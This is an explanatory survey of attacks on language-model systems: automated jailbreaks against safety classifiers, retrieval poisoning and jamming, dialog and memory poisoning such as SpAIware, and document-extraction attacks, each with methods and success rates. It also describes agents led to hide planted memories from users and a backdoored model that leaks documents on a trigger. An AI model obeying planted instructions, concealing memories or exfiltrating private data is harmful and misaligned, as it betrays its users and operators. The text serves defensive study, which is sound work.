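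Protection against jailbreaking is uneven. Davies reported that jailbreaks took 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. A model's general capability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance, so developers evidently have to work on resistance separately from capability.

Some of that work has gone into classifiers, separate programs that check a conversation and block it if it looks dangerous. An earlier Anthropic system checked questions and answers separately. Attackers got around it by splitting a request into fragments for the model to reassemble, or by having the model answer in code words that made sense only alongside the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a replacement that checks the answer together with the question. A detector that uses little compute monitors the model's internal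 activity and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a stronger classifier. In a trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of requests, compared with 0.38% for an earlier version. Testers spent about 1,736 hours attacking it and found one serious weakness but no universal jailbreak.

That result applied to people working for a bounty, and automated attackers have done better. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which searches for a prefix that gets a conversation past the classifiers. Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic ran it against the company's own deployed classifiers. One run produced 135 prefixes. In a test with 25 harmful biology prompts on three Claude models, conversations using those prefixes escaped the classifier 92–100% of the time.

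A jailbreak can make a model less competent, since decoding a cipher takes effort, and this limits what an attacker gains. Zhu and colleagues found that this loss shrinks as models improve. Across their 28 jailbreaks, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its score on science tests, while Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest effort setting lost 7.7%. Opus lost only 2% under Boundary Point Jailbreaking. The loss may be larger for agents. In a preliminary test on an agent task, a version of Opus without refusal training lost 40% on average under a subset of the jailbreaks.

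These classifiers screen for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so they would not block a planted instruction to forward a file.

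## Poisoning the document store that a system retrieves from

Retrieval poisoning means planting text in a document store so that a system later fetches it and the text changes the model's output. The attacker doesn't need to give the model an instruction or overcome a refusal. One false statement may be enough, because the model is supposed to rely on the documents it receives.

### The two conditions

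Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, set out two conditions for an effective planted text. The system must retrieve it for the question the attacker has in mind, and the text must then change the answer. For a single planted text,

P(success) = P(retrieved) × P(effect | retrieved)

The second factor is the probability that the text changes the answer once it is in the context window. If the system retrieves a text 90% of the time, but the text changes the answer in only 10% of those cases, the attack succeeds 9% of the time.

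In the main test by Zou and colleagues, the system fetched five passages per question, and a planted passage was among them 96% of the time on average. They also measured how often the model gave the attacker's answer for different numbers of planted passages among the five.

| Planted passages among the five | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model gave the attacker's answer | 48% | 76% | 84% | 90% | 100% |

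A single planted text should therefore succeed about 0.96 × 0.48 = 46% of the time. Suppose the attacker plants five, and the system retrieves each independently with probability 96%. The system retrieves all five 82% of the time, four 17% of the time and three about 1% of the time. Weighting the success rates for five, four and three retrieved texts by these probabilities gives 0.82 × 1.00 + 0.17 × 0.90 + 0.01 × 0.84, or about 98%, compared with a measured rate of 97%.

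### PoisonedRAG

The attacker in this study chooses a question and a false answer to it. They can add a few texts to the document store, but they cannot read it or query the assistant's language model. In the easier version of the attack they have the embedding model's weights, and in the harder version they know nothing about that model.

Each planted text has two parts, one for each condition. To produce the false answer, the attacker has a language model write a passage of about 30 words that supports it. The attacker then asks a model the question with only this passage as context, and has the passage rewritten until the model gives the false answer, which took one to three attempts on average. To get the text retrieved, the attacker puts the question in front of the passage, which makes the text similar to the question. An attacker with the embedding model's weights can adjust the wording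 to increase the similarity further, but this made little difference to the results.

Zou and colleagues attacked 100 questions from each of three standard datasets and planted five texts per question. The stores held 2.7 million passages (Natural Questions), 5.2 million (HotpotQA) and 8.8 million (MS MARCO). With Google's PaLM 2 as the language model, the harder version of the attack succeeded on 97%, 99% and 91% of the questions. The rates ranged from 88% to 99% across the eight models tested, which are now long out of date.

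Both parts of the planted passages mattered on Natural Questions. The system always retrieved texts that contained only the question, but they produced the false answer only 3% of the time. When the passages lacked the question in front, the system retrieved only 48% of them, and the attack's success rate fell to 69%. On HotpotQA, the passages worked just as well without the question because they already resembled it closely enough to be retrieved.

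The attack is also hard to notice. Zou and colleagues asked 1,000 unrelated questions, and the system retrieved a planted text for only 0.3% of them. None of the answers changed, so an operator who checks a sample of ordinary questions would probably see nothing wrong.

### Documents that block an answer

Some attackers want the system to give no answer rather than a false one. For example, a business with bad reviews may want an assistant to say that it has too little information to answer. Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024) call this jamming in *Machine Against the RAG*, and point out that a refusal is less suspicious than a wrong answer because it contains nothing to fact-check.

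The attacker plants a single "blocker" document, which contains the target question followed by 50 tokens that a program chooses by trial and error. In each round, the program tries 32 replacements for one token, asks the assistant the question each time, and keeps the version whose answer is closest to a refusal. The attacker doesn't need to know which models the assistant uses, but must be able to edit the document and query the assistant repeatedly. The search took 160 rounds on average, or about 5,000 queries, which a provider might well notice.

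The system retrieved over 97% of the blockers. Across six small open-weight models, they blocked answers to 28–73% of the questions that the assistant had previously answered. The same documents blocked at most 13% on larger models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Blockers optimised directly against GPT-4o stopped one answer in a test of only ten questions.

Safety training may help this attacker, since it makes refusals more common. Of the models compared, Llama-2-7B ranked safest on several safety benchmarks and was also the easiest to jam.

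### False facts and planted instructions

Zou and colleagues also tried planting a command instead of a false claim, telling the model to give the false answer whenever someone asked the question. This worked 62% of the time on Natural Questions, compared with 97% for false passages that contained no command, partly because the system retrieved the command less often.

A filter that looks for commands will miss a passage that falsely states that a company has a new chief executive, because the passage contains no commands. Training a model to ignore instructions in documents doesn't help either, because a model that repeats the false claim is using the document as the designers intended.

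Shafran and colleagues tested two attacks on models trained with StruQ, a method that teaches a model to ignore instructions in its data. One attack planted an instruction to refuse, and the other used optimised blockers, which contain no command. On Llama-3-8B, StruQ reduced the instruction's success rate from 55% to 15%, but the blockers' rate rose from 35% to 40%. On Mistral-7B, the instruction's rate fell from 70% to 20% and the blockers' rate rose from 35% to 50%. On an older Llama model, both attacks became more successful. A stronger method, SecAlign, held both to 20% or less on all three models. Each test had only 20 questions, so small differences mean little. The blockers are also strings of odd tokens, so SecAlign's success against them doesn't show that it would stop a plausible lie.

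Planted instructions are more useful to an attacker when the target is an agent, because they can specify an action as well as an answer. However, the attacker may not know what the user will ask. *AgentPoison* (2024) describes one solution, an optimised trigger phrase that moves any request containing it into a small region of the embedding space where the planted entries are the nearest neighbours. The attacker must still get the trigger into the request.

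The attack in *Zombie Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) needs no trigger. The attacker only publishes a web page, and the agent copies text from it into its long-term memory, which holds 3,000 entries. The attacker surrounds the planted instruction with sentences about many common subjects, so that some copy will resemble almost any later task. Agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4.7-Flash first carried out 300 tasks designed to lead them to the page, then 20 unrelated ones. The memory ended up with about 240 copies of the instruction. These made up less than a tenth of the entries but about 23 of the 50 that the system ranked highest for a later task.

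Few attackers could arrange 300 rounds of exposure, so these figures describe a heavily polluted store. The attack succeeded about 77% of the time when agents saved the raw text, but 15% of the time or less when they saved a summary or a lesson drawn from it.

### Poisoning under realistic conditions

All these attacks require some way to write to the store. This is easy for a store built from public sources, since anyone can publish a web page or a review. Zou and colleagues cite a conservative estimate that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of Wikipedia documents. Company stores may also contain customer feedback or other text from outsiders. If only trusted staff can add documents, the attacker needs an insider or a stolen account.

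A large document store can still be poisoned. PoisonedRAG succeeded on 95% of the Natural Questions set in a store of 21 million Wikipedia passages. A planted text competes only with the passages most similar to the question, so a million documents on other subjects offer little protection. More good passages on the same subject should help. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) tested 13 attacks in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* and found that the attacks' success dropped significantly on expanded versions of the standard datasets.

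Fetching more passages dilutes the planted ones but is not a complete defence. PoisonedRAG still succeeded 41% of the time on HotpotQA when the system retrieved 50 passages per question and only about a tenth of them were planted. When Shafran and colleagues raised the number of passages from three to ten, the blocking attack's success rate fell from 72% to 26% on Vicuna-7B but only from 60% to 51% on Llama-2-7B.

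Attackers must also guess the user's question, which can be phrased in many ways. Rewording the questions reduced PoisonedRAG's success on Natural Questions only from 97% to 87%, but it almost stopped the blocking attack. With Llama-2-7B, the system still retrieved the blocker for 68% of the reworded questions, but only 10% went unanswered. Rewording therefore mainly weakened the blocker's effect after retrieval, because the optimised tokens depended on the exact question.

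The largest drop comes from the way many products prepare and select documents. They split documents into short chunks, run the usual similarity search, and then re-sort the results with a reranker, a second model that reads the question together with each chunk. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Confundo* that a planted text inside a longer document may be split between two chunks, neither of which works alone. A reranker makes the attack harder still because it favours passages that answer the question clearly.

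Nie, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the combined effect in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*. The table gives attack success rates on Natural Questions with GPT-4o for PoisonedRAG, two other published attacks, and CRCP, their new attack designed for such systems.

| Attack | Simple retrieval | With chunking and reranking |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 88.2% | 13.3% |
| The RAG Paradox | 90.2% | 15.1% |
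| Joint-GCG | 94.3% | 32.2% |
| CRCP | 92.8% | 92.2% |

CRCP makes each short stretch of the planted text complete in itself, and optimises it against both an embedding model and a reranker similar to the target's. Chunking and reranking stopped most attacks that ignored them, but not CRCP, which was designed for them. A CRCP attacker needs either a similar reranker to optimise against or access to the real one's scores. Hu and colleagues assumed an attacker with even less access, who cannot query the target at all. They trained a language model to write planted texts that survive chunking and rewording, and their attack was up to 1.68 times as effective as earlier ones at producing false answers.

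### Defences made for retrieval

Several defences look for signs of poisoning in the retrieved passages. TrustRAG groups the passages by similarity, removes suspicious clusters, and has the model weigh what remains against its own knowledge. RobustRAG gets a separate answer from each passage or small group, then combines the answers to limit the influence of any one bad passage. Nie and colleagues tested the CRCP attack against TrustRAG and three other defences, and it still succeeded 65–86% of the time, compared with 89–96% without a defence.

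Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, showed how much such results depend on the number of planted texts and on the scoring. They tested adapted versions of these defences on Llama-3-8B, and first counted an attack as successful if the false answer appeared anywhere in the reply. With five planted texts per HotpotQA question, TrustRAG reduced the count from 96 to 32 out of 100. With one, the count stayed at 60, because TrustRAG removed the false answer from 20 replies but introduced it into 20 others. When Dahal and Xiong read these 40 pairs of replies, they found 16 real successes for the defence and six real failures. The other 14 replies in which TrustRAG had introduced the false answer questioned or rejected it. The researchers also used a language model to count only the replies that endorsed the false answer, and the total was 35 without TrustRAG and 11 with it.

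Telling the model to be cautious about unreliable evidence made matters worse. Endorsements, as counted by the same judge, rose from 35 to 61 on HotpotQA and from 42 to 55 on Natural Questions. It is also unclear how TrustRAG affects accuracy in ordinary use, because the judge could not decide whether most of its answers to clean questions were correct.

Other detectors look for unusual gaps in the similarity scores of the retrieved passages. Dahal and Xiong found that these detectors caught 59 of 60 successful attacks on HotpotQA that used one planted text, but none of the 96 that used five. A single planted text probably stands out from the genuine passages around it, while five can fill the context and leave no genuine passages for comparison. TrustRAG did well against five planted texts, so combining it with these detectors might work better than using either alone, though the attacker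 would still choose how many texts to plant.

Some published detection rates are misleading because a filter can score well by spotting a giveaway in the planted texts without recognising false content. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, reviewed 21 evaluations of defences. At least eight used planted texts that repeat the target question word for word, as PoisonedRAG's do, and five used texts with another giveaway, such as unusual length or repetition. Kumar and Sahaym tested the effect by deleting the repeated question from PoisonedRAG's texts. The system still retrieved 93% of them, but the share that the RAGuard filter missed rose from 19% to 76%. Twelve of the 21 evaluations also did not report how often the defence, as deployed, would reject genuine documents.

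A system that ranked sources by trust would not need to recognise a lie from its wording. Some defences already give sources fixed weights, but Kumar and Sahaym found none that both kept a trust score for each source and defined how to update it from feedback. Such a score would help little against an attacker who edits a page on a site the system already trusts.

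## Dialog and memory poisoning: attacks that outlast one reply

Dialog poisoning means planting an instruction in a conversation's history, which the software sends to the model again with every turn. The instruction can therefore affect later answers whatever the user asks, whereas text planted in a document store affects an answer only if the question causes it to be retrieved. Memory poisoning means planting text in the notes that an assistant carries from one session to the next.

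### Dialog poisoning through images and sounds

*Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs* (Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) described dialog poisoning against chatbots that accept pictures or audio. The attack can work on a chatbot with no internet access because the victim supplies the attacker's file, for example by asking about a picture from an email. The attacker never sees the conversation but needs a copy of the model's weights.

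The attacker alters the picture so that the model's first reply contains an instruction. If *t* is the user's question, *x* the picture and *y* the reply the attacker wants, a program searches for the change δ that minimises

−log P(*y* | *t*, *x* + δ)

This resembles the search for jailbreak strings, but pixels can change by tiny amounts, so the program can follow the gradient directly instead of testing replacement tokens one by one. The attacker has to guess the question, and the researchers used a plain request to describe the image.

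The attacker doesn't need to do anything after that. The model's first reply includes a statement that it will follow the instruction. This statement stays in the conversation history, and the model tends to act on it in later replies. The effect ends with the conversation because a new one starts with an empty history.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested small versions of two open models, LLaVA and PandaGPT. An altered picture made LLaVA talk like a pirate for the rest of the conversation, and an altered recording made PandaGPT keep mentioning Italy. Both models could still discuss what the picture or recording contained. The researchers presented sample dialogs as proofs of concept and reported no success rates. They set no limit on how much the picture could change, and the user could read the instruction in the first reply.

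Schlarmann and Hein (2026), in *Visual Memory Injection Attacks for Multi-Turn Conversations*, found a way to do without the visible announcement. The picture itself usually stays in the context window, so it can influence a much later reply directly. Their program looks for an altered picture *x′* that maximises

log P(*y*₁ | *t*₁, *x′*) + log P(*y*ₙ | *c*, *t*ₙ, *x′*)

The first term rewards a normal answer *y*₁ to the opening question *t*₁. The second rewards the attacker's message *y*ₙ when the user raises a chosen topic *t*ₙ after a conversation *c*. The program varies the length of *c* during the search. It can change each colour value by at most 8 steps out of 255, so the changes are hard to see. A simpler version that optimised only the attacker's message failed almost completely after the first turn.

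Schlarmann and Hein optimised pictures on conversations of up to eight turns and tested them on three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Some pictures still worked after more than 25 unrelated turns. For example, when a user asked which stock to buy, the model recommended GameStop. An attack counted as a success only if the attacker's message had not appeared earlier in the conversation. Success varied widely between models and topics, but an attacker can test many pictures and publish only the ones that work. The attack requires the weights of the target model or of the open model it was built from, and Schlarmann and Hein did not show it working on models available only through an online interface.

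### How assistants store and load memories

OpenAI added long-term memory to ChatGPT in February 2024 and extended it to most of its plans that September, according to The Hacker News' *Spyware via Memory Function* (2024).

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) compares the two main ways assistants select what to store. In ChatGPT, the model itself calls a memory tool when it judges something worth keeping. Other assistants use a separate memory manager, such as Mem0, which reads the conversation and extracts facts from it. In both cases, a language model makes the selection, and text in a document can influence it.

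Systems also differ in how they load memories. ChatGPT puts all its stored memories into the context window. Mem0 runs a similarity search and loads only the memories closest to the request, much as RAG does with documents. A third design uses another model to pick the relevant memories. Personal agents such as OpenClaw keep their memory in ordinary text files, load some of them for each task, and edit them as they work.

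These designs determine how long planted text remains active. Brodt and colleagues distinguish two kinds of persistence. In retrieval-dependent persistence, the text takes effect only when the system fetches it in response to a request that resembles it, as with a poisoned email or document. In retrieval-independent persistence, the software loads the text in every session, whatever the user asks.

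The retrieval-independent kind guarantees that the model will read the text, but the model may still ignore it. Brodt and colleagues' claim that this kind guarantees the text becomes active again is therefore too strong. Some long-term memory also depends on retrieval. In Mem0, for example, a similarity search still has to select a memory before the model reads it.

### The ChatGPT memory attacks of 2024

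Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, by Johann Rehberger, describes an attack on ChatGPT's macOS app. When the user had ChatGPT read a web page, instructions on the page made it save a memory. The memory contained instructions to include an image in ChatGPT's replies, with the text of the conversation in the image's web address. Loading the image sent the text to the attacker's server. Because ChatGPT loaded the memory in every new conversation, one visit to the page exposed everything the user typed from then on.

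Rehberger told OpenAI in May 2024 that web pages could plant false memories, and OpenAI closed the report as a model safety issue, not a security concern. He sent the full SpAIware demonstration in June. In September, OpenAI fixed the leak by adding to the macOS app a web address check that the web version had used since December 2023, but pages could still write to the memory. His Embrace The Red post *Sorry, ChatGPT Is Under Maintenance* shows that a planted memory could also do harm without leaking anything, by making ChatGPT refuse to work in every chat until the user deleted the memory.

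In October 2024, Rehberger described a version that the attacker could update remotely in Embrace The Red's *AI Domination*. The planted memory told ChatGPT to open a page on GitHub at the start of each conversation and follow the instructions there. ChatGPT reused saved copies of pages it had already visited, so the memory also contained a counter that pointed to the next page in a numbered series. By adding pages, Rehberger changed the user's name in ChatGPT's memory and had it generate an image. He also found a way around the new check, so data could get out again. He advised OpenAI to ask users before saving a memory and to stop ChatGPT from calling tools automatically once it had read untrusted text.

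With remote updating, the attacker need not decide in advance what the planted text will do. Brodt and colleagues point out that this requires internet access, so that the assistant can fetch pages, and persistence, because an assistant that loses the planted instruction will not check for new ones.

ChatGPT's memory remained vulnerable for a long time. In Radware's *ZombieAgent*, which Brodt and colleagues date to January 2026, an attacker used a file that the user shared with ChatGPT to write instructions to its memory. ChatGPT then carried out those instructions before answering any question.

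### Planted facts

A false fact saved in an assistant's memory can work as an attack even if it contains no command. In *Beyond Prompt Injection*, a 2026 post for the security company Forcepoint, Faizan gives the example of a travel assistant that reads a page with hidden text. The text presents a fake company as the official provider for emergency bookings, and the assistant saves this as a fact. A month later the user's flight is cancelled, and the assistant recommends the fake company.

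Forcepoint's demonstration is a short Python program with no language model in it. It uses fixed patterns to extract the sentence from the page and a list of keywords to retrieve it. The program makes the idea easy to follow, but it cannot show how often a real assistant would save or repeat the claim. The idea is still plausible, because Microsoft (2026) has seen many real attempts to plant lasting product recommendations through "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages.

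Pulipaka and colleagues tested real models. Their attacker controls a document that the user shows to the assistant, and wants it to save a false memory about the user. The attack has three stages:

P(success) = P(stored) × P(loaded | stored) × P(acted on | loaded)

One language model wrote candidate texts to get false memories stored, and another criticised the texts that failed, until they had a template that worked with many documents and many false memories. The table gives results for 200 memories meant to change an agent's actions, such as where it uploads files. The last two columns cover only sessions in which the planted memory was already in the context window.

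| Model | Stored by the model's own tool | Stored by a separate manager | Acted on, related request | Acted on, unrelated request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.0% | 61.5% | 83% | 14% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 46.5% | 79% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 5.5% | 60% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 59.0% | 89% | 17% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 81.0% | 65.0% | 82% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 88.5% | 82.5% | 80% | 11% |

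A separate model that chose which memories to load picked the planted one for 94–98% of related requests and 13–18% of unrelated ones. Across all three stages, the attack succeeded 3–66% of the time on related requests, depending on the model, and at most 5% of the time on unrelated ones. The low figures in the last column suggest that a planted memory of this kind would have little effect in most sessions even if the software loaded it every time. This does not extend to a memory like SpAIware's, which applies to every conversation.

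Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely stored planted memories about actions, but it stored 64% of those about preferences and beliefs. Some of the difference between models comes from the surrounding software, since GPT-5.5 stored fewer planted memories when the researchers gave it a setup like Claude's or Gemini's. When they tried some of the successful attacks on the live products, ChatGPT and Claude each saved the planted memory in 24 of 25 cases. This shows that the results carry over to real products, but it is not a general success rate because the attacks were already known to work.

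*When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests a harder attack, in which the attacker sends one email, gets no feedback and cannot try again. To succeed, the email must make the agent save a false memory, not reveal it to the user, and act on it in a later session. Zhang and colleagues trained a model to write such emails by having it practise on their own copy of a typical agent. In 56 test cases, the emails met all three conditions 87.5% of the time on OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 and 71.4% of the time on Anthropic's Claude Code SDK with Sonnet 4.6. Agents like these can check an inbox on a schedule while the user is away, which makes this a zero-click attack.

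*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) reports that attacks had an average success rate of about 50% across two agents, and that they succeeded more often when an agent read and wrote memories more aggressively.

### How long a planted memory survives

Some assistants keep only their most recent history, up to a fixed length, and drop the oldest part as new text comes in. If each session adds 2,000 tokens to a memory of 10,000, a planted instruction is gone after five more sessions. The *Zombie Agents* study, discussed earlier for its attack on a searchable memory, also got around this limit by planting an instruction to reread the attacker's web page before every action. Each visit put a fresh copy of the instruction into memory.

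Yang and colleagues gave these agents three tasks that led them to the page, followed by 20 unrelated ones. The instruction stayed in memory throughout, while ordinary injections disappeared once the memory filled up. Warnings in the prompt to distrust outside text lowered the attack's success rate by only about 10–15 percentage points, leaving it above 60%. The attack needs the page to stay online, and an operator could block the address. An attacker can presumably also change the instructions by editing the page, though, as in Rehberger's attack.

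In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when an agent encounters the planted text only once. They added it to a single tool result, then had the agent continue with a series of up to 60 ordinary tasks. They tested five open-source memory systems, mainly with the model GPT-5.6 Luna.

When all the tasks were of the same kind and the attacker had tailored the text to the memory system, the agent pursued the attacker's goal in 9–46% of later tasks. Graphiti had the lowest rate. It stored the text in every run but loaded it for only 31% of later tasks. Graphiti's search returns short facts about how things are related, and in one run the researchers inspected, those facts left out the planted text.

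In longer series of mixed tasks, the effect faded over time in four of the five systems. It did not fade in Letta, which keeps a core block of memory in every session. Letta's agent pursued the attacker's goal in about 15% of tasks both soon after the attack was planted and more than 30 tasks later, as one would expect if the attack can persist without being retrieved.

When the memory already held about 50 ordinary conversations, Letta's agent no longer acted on the planted text at all, probably because the text seldom reached the core block. In the other four systems, the agent acted on it in 1.5–5.3% of later tasks. Most laboratory tests start with an empty or small memory, so they may well overstate the danger to a long-time user. But even a low rate adds up over many tasks. With the Memora system, the agent pursued the attacker's goal at least once in 45% of runs.

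Planted text also multiplied inside the memory. An agent that acts on a planted memory may save a record of what it did, and that record can repeat the instruction. In A-MEM, another of the five systems, 63% of the later tasks that loaded tailored text loaded at least one of these newer copies. The copies stay within one agent's memory, so this is not yet a worm, but deleting only the original entry may leave the instruction in place.

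### The forms of persistence by lifetime

The table orders these attacks by how long the planted text can keep acting.

| Lifetime | Example | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| One reply | An altered recording that makes a chatbot output a single phishing message | The reply is complete |
| One conversation | Dialog poisoning, or an altered picture that stays in the context window | The user starts a new conversation, or the software trims the history |
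| Whenever retrieved | A poisoned document, or an entry in a searchable memory | Someone deletes the entry, or other entries outrank it |
| Every session until removed | A SpAIware memory in ChatGPT | Someone finds and deletes the memory and any copies |

An attack that lasts only one reply can do as much harm as a longer one, for example by sending a payment. A poisoned document can stay in a store as long as a saved memory stays in ChatGPT, but it takes effect less often. Some agents also load configuration files in every session, and several worms write to those files.

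Removing a poisoned memory depends on somebody noticing it. Zhang and colleagues assume that users rarely inspect an agent's memory. This seems realistic, because the memory may be spread over files on a server or stored in a database that people cannot easily read. A false preference or a fake supplier may also look like the entries around it.

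## Privacy leakage: what can be extracted and how it gets out

The SpAIware memory sent a user's conversations to an attacker. Any text in a context window can leak, because the model can repeat or paraphrase it. Some leaks happen without an attacker. In an example from *RAG Security and Privacy* (2025), someone asks a medical assistant about the side effects of radiation therapy, and the answer includes a patient's details from a confidential file.

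### Four kinds of leak and how to measure them

The operator's instructions are in the context window for every response, so a user can try to make the model repeat them. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, trace the term "prompt leaking" to a 2022 paper by Perez and Ribeiro. A tester who has the instructions can measure how much of them the model's output reproduces. The harm depends on what the instructions contain, and may be small if they are only a few rules about tone.

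Membership inference reveals only whether a particular record is in the store. That can be sensitive in itself, for example if the store belongs to an addiction clinic. The attacker already has the record, or a guess at it, and in one version simply asks the assistant whether it appears in the retrieved material. Researchers score these attacks with two rates:

true positive rate = records in the store that the attack reports as present / all tested records in the store

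false positive rate = records outside the store that the attack reports as present / all tested records outside the store

Judging an attack requires both its true positive rate and its false positive rate, because an attack that always answers "yes" has a true positive rate of 100%. Suppose an attacker tests 10,000 people, of whom 100 are in the store. With a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 10%, the attack correctly names 90 people and wrongly names 990, so a "yes" is right only 8% of the time. If the false positive rate is 0.1%, the attack wrongly names about 10 people, and a "yes" is right 90% of the time. Researchers therefore often report the true positive rate at a fixed, low false positive rate.

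An attacker may also want names, phone numbers or email addresses from the store. One method is to send the beginning of a sentence that a phone number would complete, which requires guessing what kind of data is stored. Testers score the attack by the number of distinct, genuine items recovered. They have to check each item against the store, because a model can invent a plausible phone number.

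The basic measure for whole documents is the extraction rate, which is the number of distinct documents recovered divided by the number in the store. The output may reproduce a document in full, in part or in paraphrase, so researchers also compare its wording and meaning with the original.

### Extracting whole documents

Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024), in *Unleashing Worms and Extracting Data*, argue that a jailbreak lets an attacker go from extracting single items to extracting whole documents. They assume the attacker is an ordinary user who can query the chatbot repeatedly. This user knows nothing about the stored data, but knows which embedding model the chatbot uses and can run it.

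The researchers built a medical chatbot as a target and gave it 1,000 records of real conversations between patients and doctors. Each query combined a fixed role-play jailbreak, which told the model to output every retrieved document, with a suffix of odd tokens that controlled which documents the system retrieved.

To write a suffix, the attacker picks a target vector in the embedding space. A program then goes through the suffix token by token, tries 512 random replacements for each token, and keeps those that bring the whole query's embedding closer to the target. It stops after three passes, or earlier if the cosine similarity between the query's embedding and the target reaches 0.7.

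In the adaptive version, the attacker averages the embeddings of the documents recovered so far and aims the next query at a target far from that average. This recovered 80.6% of the records with 800 queries. Random suffixes and targets drawn at random from the range typical of English text each recovered less than 20%. The table shows how the adaptive result changed with the chatbot's design.

| Chatbot | Records recovered with 800 queries |
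|---|---|
| Main test: 20 documents per query, GTE-base embeddings, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 80.6% |
| 10 documents per query | 64.5% |
| 5 documents per query | 43.4% |
| MPNet embeddings | 98.8% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro as the language model | 42.9% |

The range of 80–99.8% in the paper's abstract leaves out the weaker settings. Gemini 1.0 Pro leaked less because it output only about four of the 20 documents it received, while Gemini 1.5 Flash output about 18. If the jailbreak works, a model that follows instructions more completely can therefore leak more.

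The store was also small relative to the number of queries. It held 1,000 documents, while 800 queries returning 20 documents each could return 16,000, counting repeats. The same number of queries could recover at most 16% of a store of 100,000 documents.

Knowing the store's embedding model is important for this attack. In *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*, Qi, Sahu and colleagues (2026) tested it with matching and mismatched embedding models. It worked well only when the attacker and the store used the same model, probably because strings of odd tokens get unrelated vectors in different models.

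### Extraction with ordinary-looking questions

A query that combines a jailbreak with odd tokens is easy to detect. In *Silent Leaks*, Wang, Qu and colleagues (2026) put input filters in front of several RAG systems. The filters stopped every query from three earlier extraction attacks, including Cohen and colleagues' attack. The paper's own attack, IKEA, asks only questions that a normal user might ask, such as how doctors diagnose genetic disorders.

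The attacker only needs to know the store's general topic. The attack program uses a language model to list varied concepts related to that topic and write a question about one of them. If the assistant refuses or gives an unrelated answer, the program then avoids similar concepts. If the answer is useful, the program picks a new concept close to the answer but as far as possible from the question, so that the next question reaches neighbouring documents.

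The researchers tested IKEA by asking 256 questions of a store of about 112,000 medical records. The system passed four passages to the model per question, so the attack could reach at most 1,024 records, less than 1% of the store. With the input filters on, 92% of the questions got an answer, and 88% of the 1,024 places went to passages the attacker had not reached before. The paper says that IKEA "extracts over 91% of text chunks", which is easy to misread as a share of the store. On a store of 1,270 entries about Pokémon, the rate corresponding to the 88% was 56%, or about 570 entries, which is 45% of that store.

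Even these counts overstate the leakage, because they include every passage the system retrieved when it gave an answer, however little of the passage the answer used. The wording of IKEA's answers overlapped with the medical records by only about 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.96 for the attack by Cohen and colleagues with no filters present.

The answers still contained useful information. A model given the extracted text as reference answered 92% of multiple-choice questions about Pokémon correctly. But a substitute RAG system built from 512 rounds of extraction scored only 43%, so the abstract's claim that such a copy performs close to the original seems too strong.

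IKEA is hard to detect. Wang and colleagues tested two detectors, set to wrongly flag 1% of normal use. The detectors caught at least 97% of the attacks by two older methods but at most 3% of IKEA's. Replacing some of the retrieved passages with irrelevant ones hampered IKEA, but it also ruined the system's answers to normal questions.

Qi and colleagues independently compared six attacks and got a different ranking from Wang and colleagues. Without defences, new passages filled an average of 60.9% of retrieval slots under the attack by Cohen and colleagues and 24.5% under IKEA. Wang and colleagues had measured 41% for the Cohen attack and 87% for IKEA on medical records. The studies used different data stores and retrieval settings, so neither ranking can be assumed to hold for other systems.

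IKEA did score higher, 31.3% to 24.0%, when the system discarded passages below a minimum similarity to the query. IKEA's questions closely resemble stored documents, which odd tokens rarely do. A high enough threshold stopped nearly all extraction by any method, but it also removed passages that ordinary users needed.

IKEA is probably the lesser danger to privacy. A question about genetic disorders tends to produce general medical knowledge rather than a patient's name, and Qi and colleagues found that IKEA's paraphrased answers leaked much less sensitive detail. The attack is better suited to copying a valuable collection that someone else paid to build.

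*RAGLeak* (2026) describes a way to leak documents without using exact copies, which are easy to detect, or paraphrases, which lose detail. The attacker supplies a language model that behaves normally until a query contains a trigger, then outputs the retrieved documents in encoded form. The attack requires an operator to install this model.

### From disclosure to theft

In all these extraction attacks, the data goes to the person chatting with the assistant. This is harmful if the assistant can read documents that the person isn't allowed to see, such as other patients' records. But an assistant that searches only the user's own mailbox leaks nothing by showing the user an email from it. To steal that email, an outsider has to get instructions into the assistant's context window and then get the data out.

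*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) names three capabilities that together make data theft possible: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. A single tool can provide all three. Willison's example is a connector that let agents work with the code-hosting site GitHub. It could read private code and public issues, which anyone can file, and it could publish proposed changes. An attacker could file an issue with instructions that made the agent copy private material into a public proposal.

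Stolen text often leaves the system inside a web address, as in the SpAIware attack. The attacker's server logs each request for that address, and the attacker reads the text from the log. Text can also leave by email, as when the Morris II worm appends private data to the messages it uses to spread.

Willison's claim that an attacker can "easily" steal data from an agent with all three capabilities overstates the risk for models as resistant as the best in Gray Swan's arena. Several design rules for agents require removing one of the three. This prevents this kind of theft but not other harm, such as deleted files.

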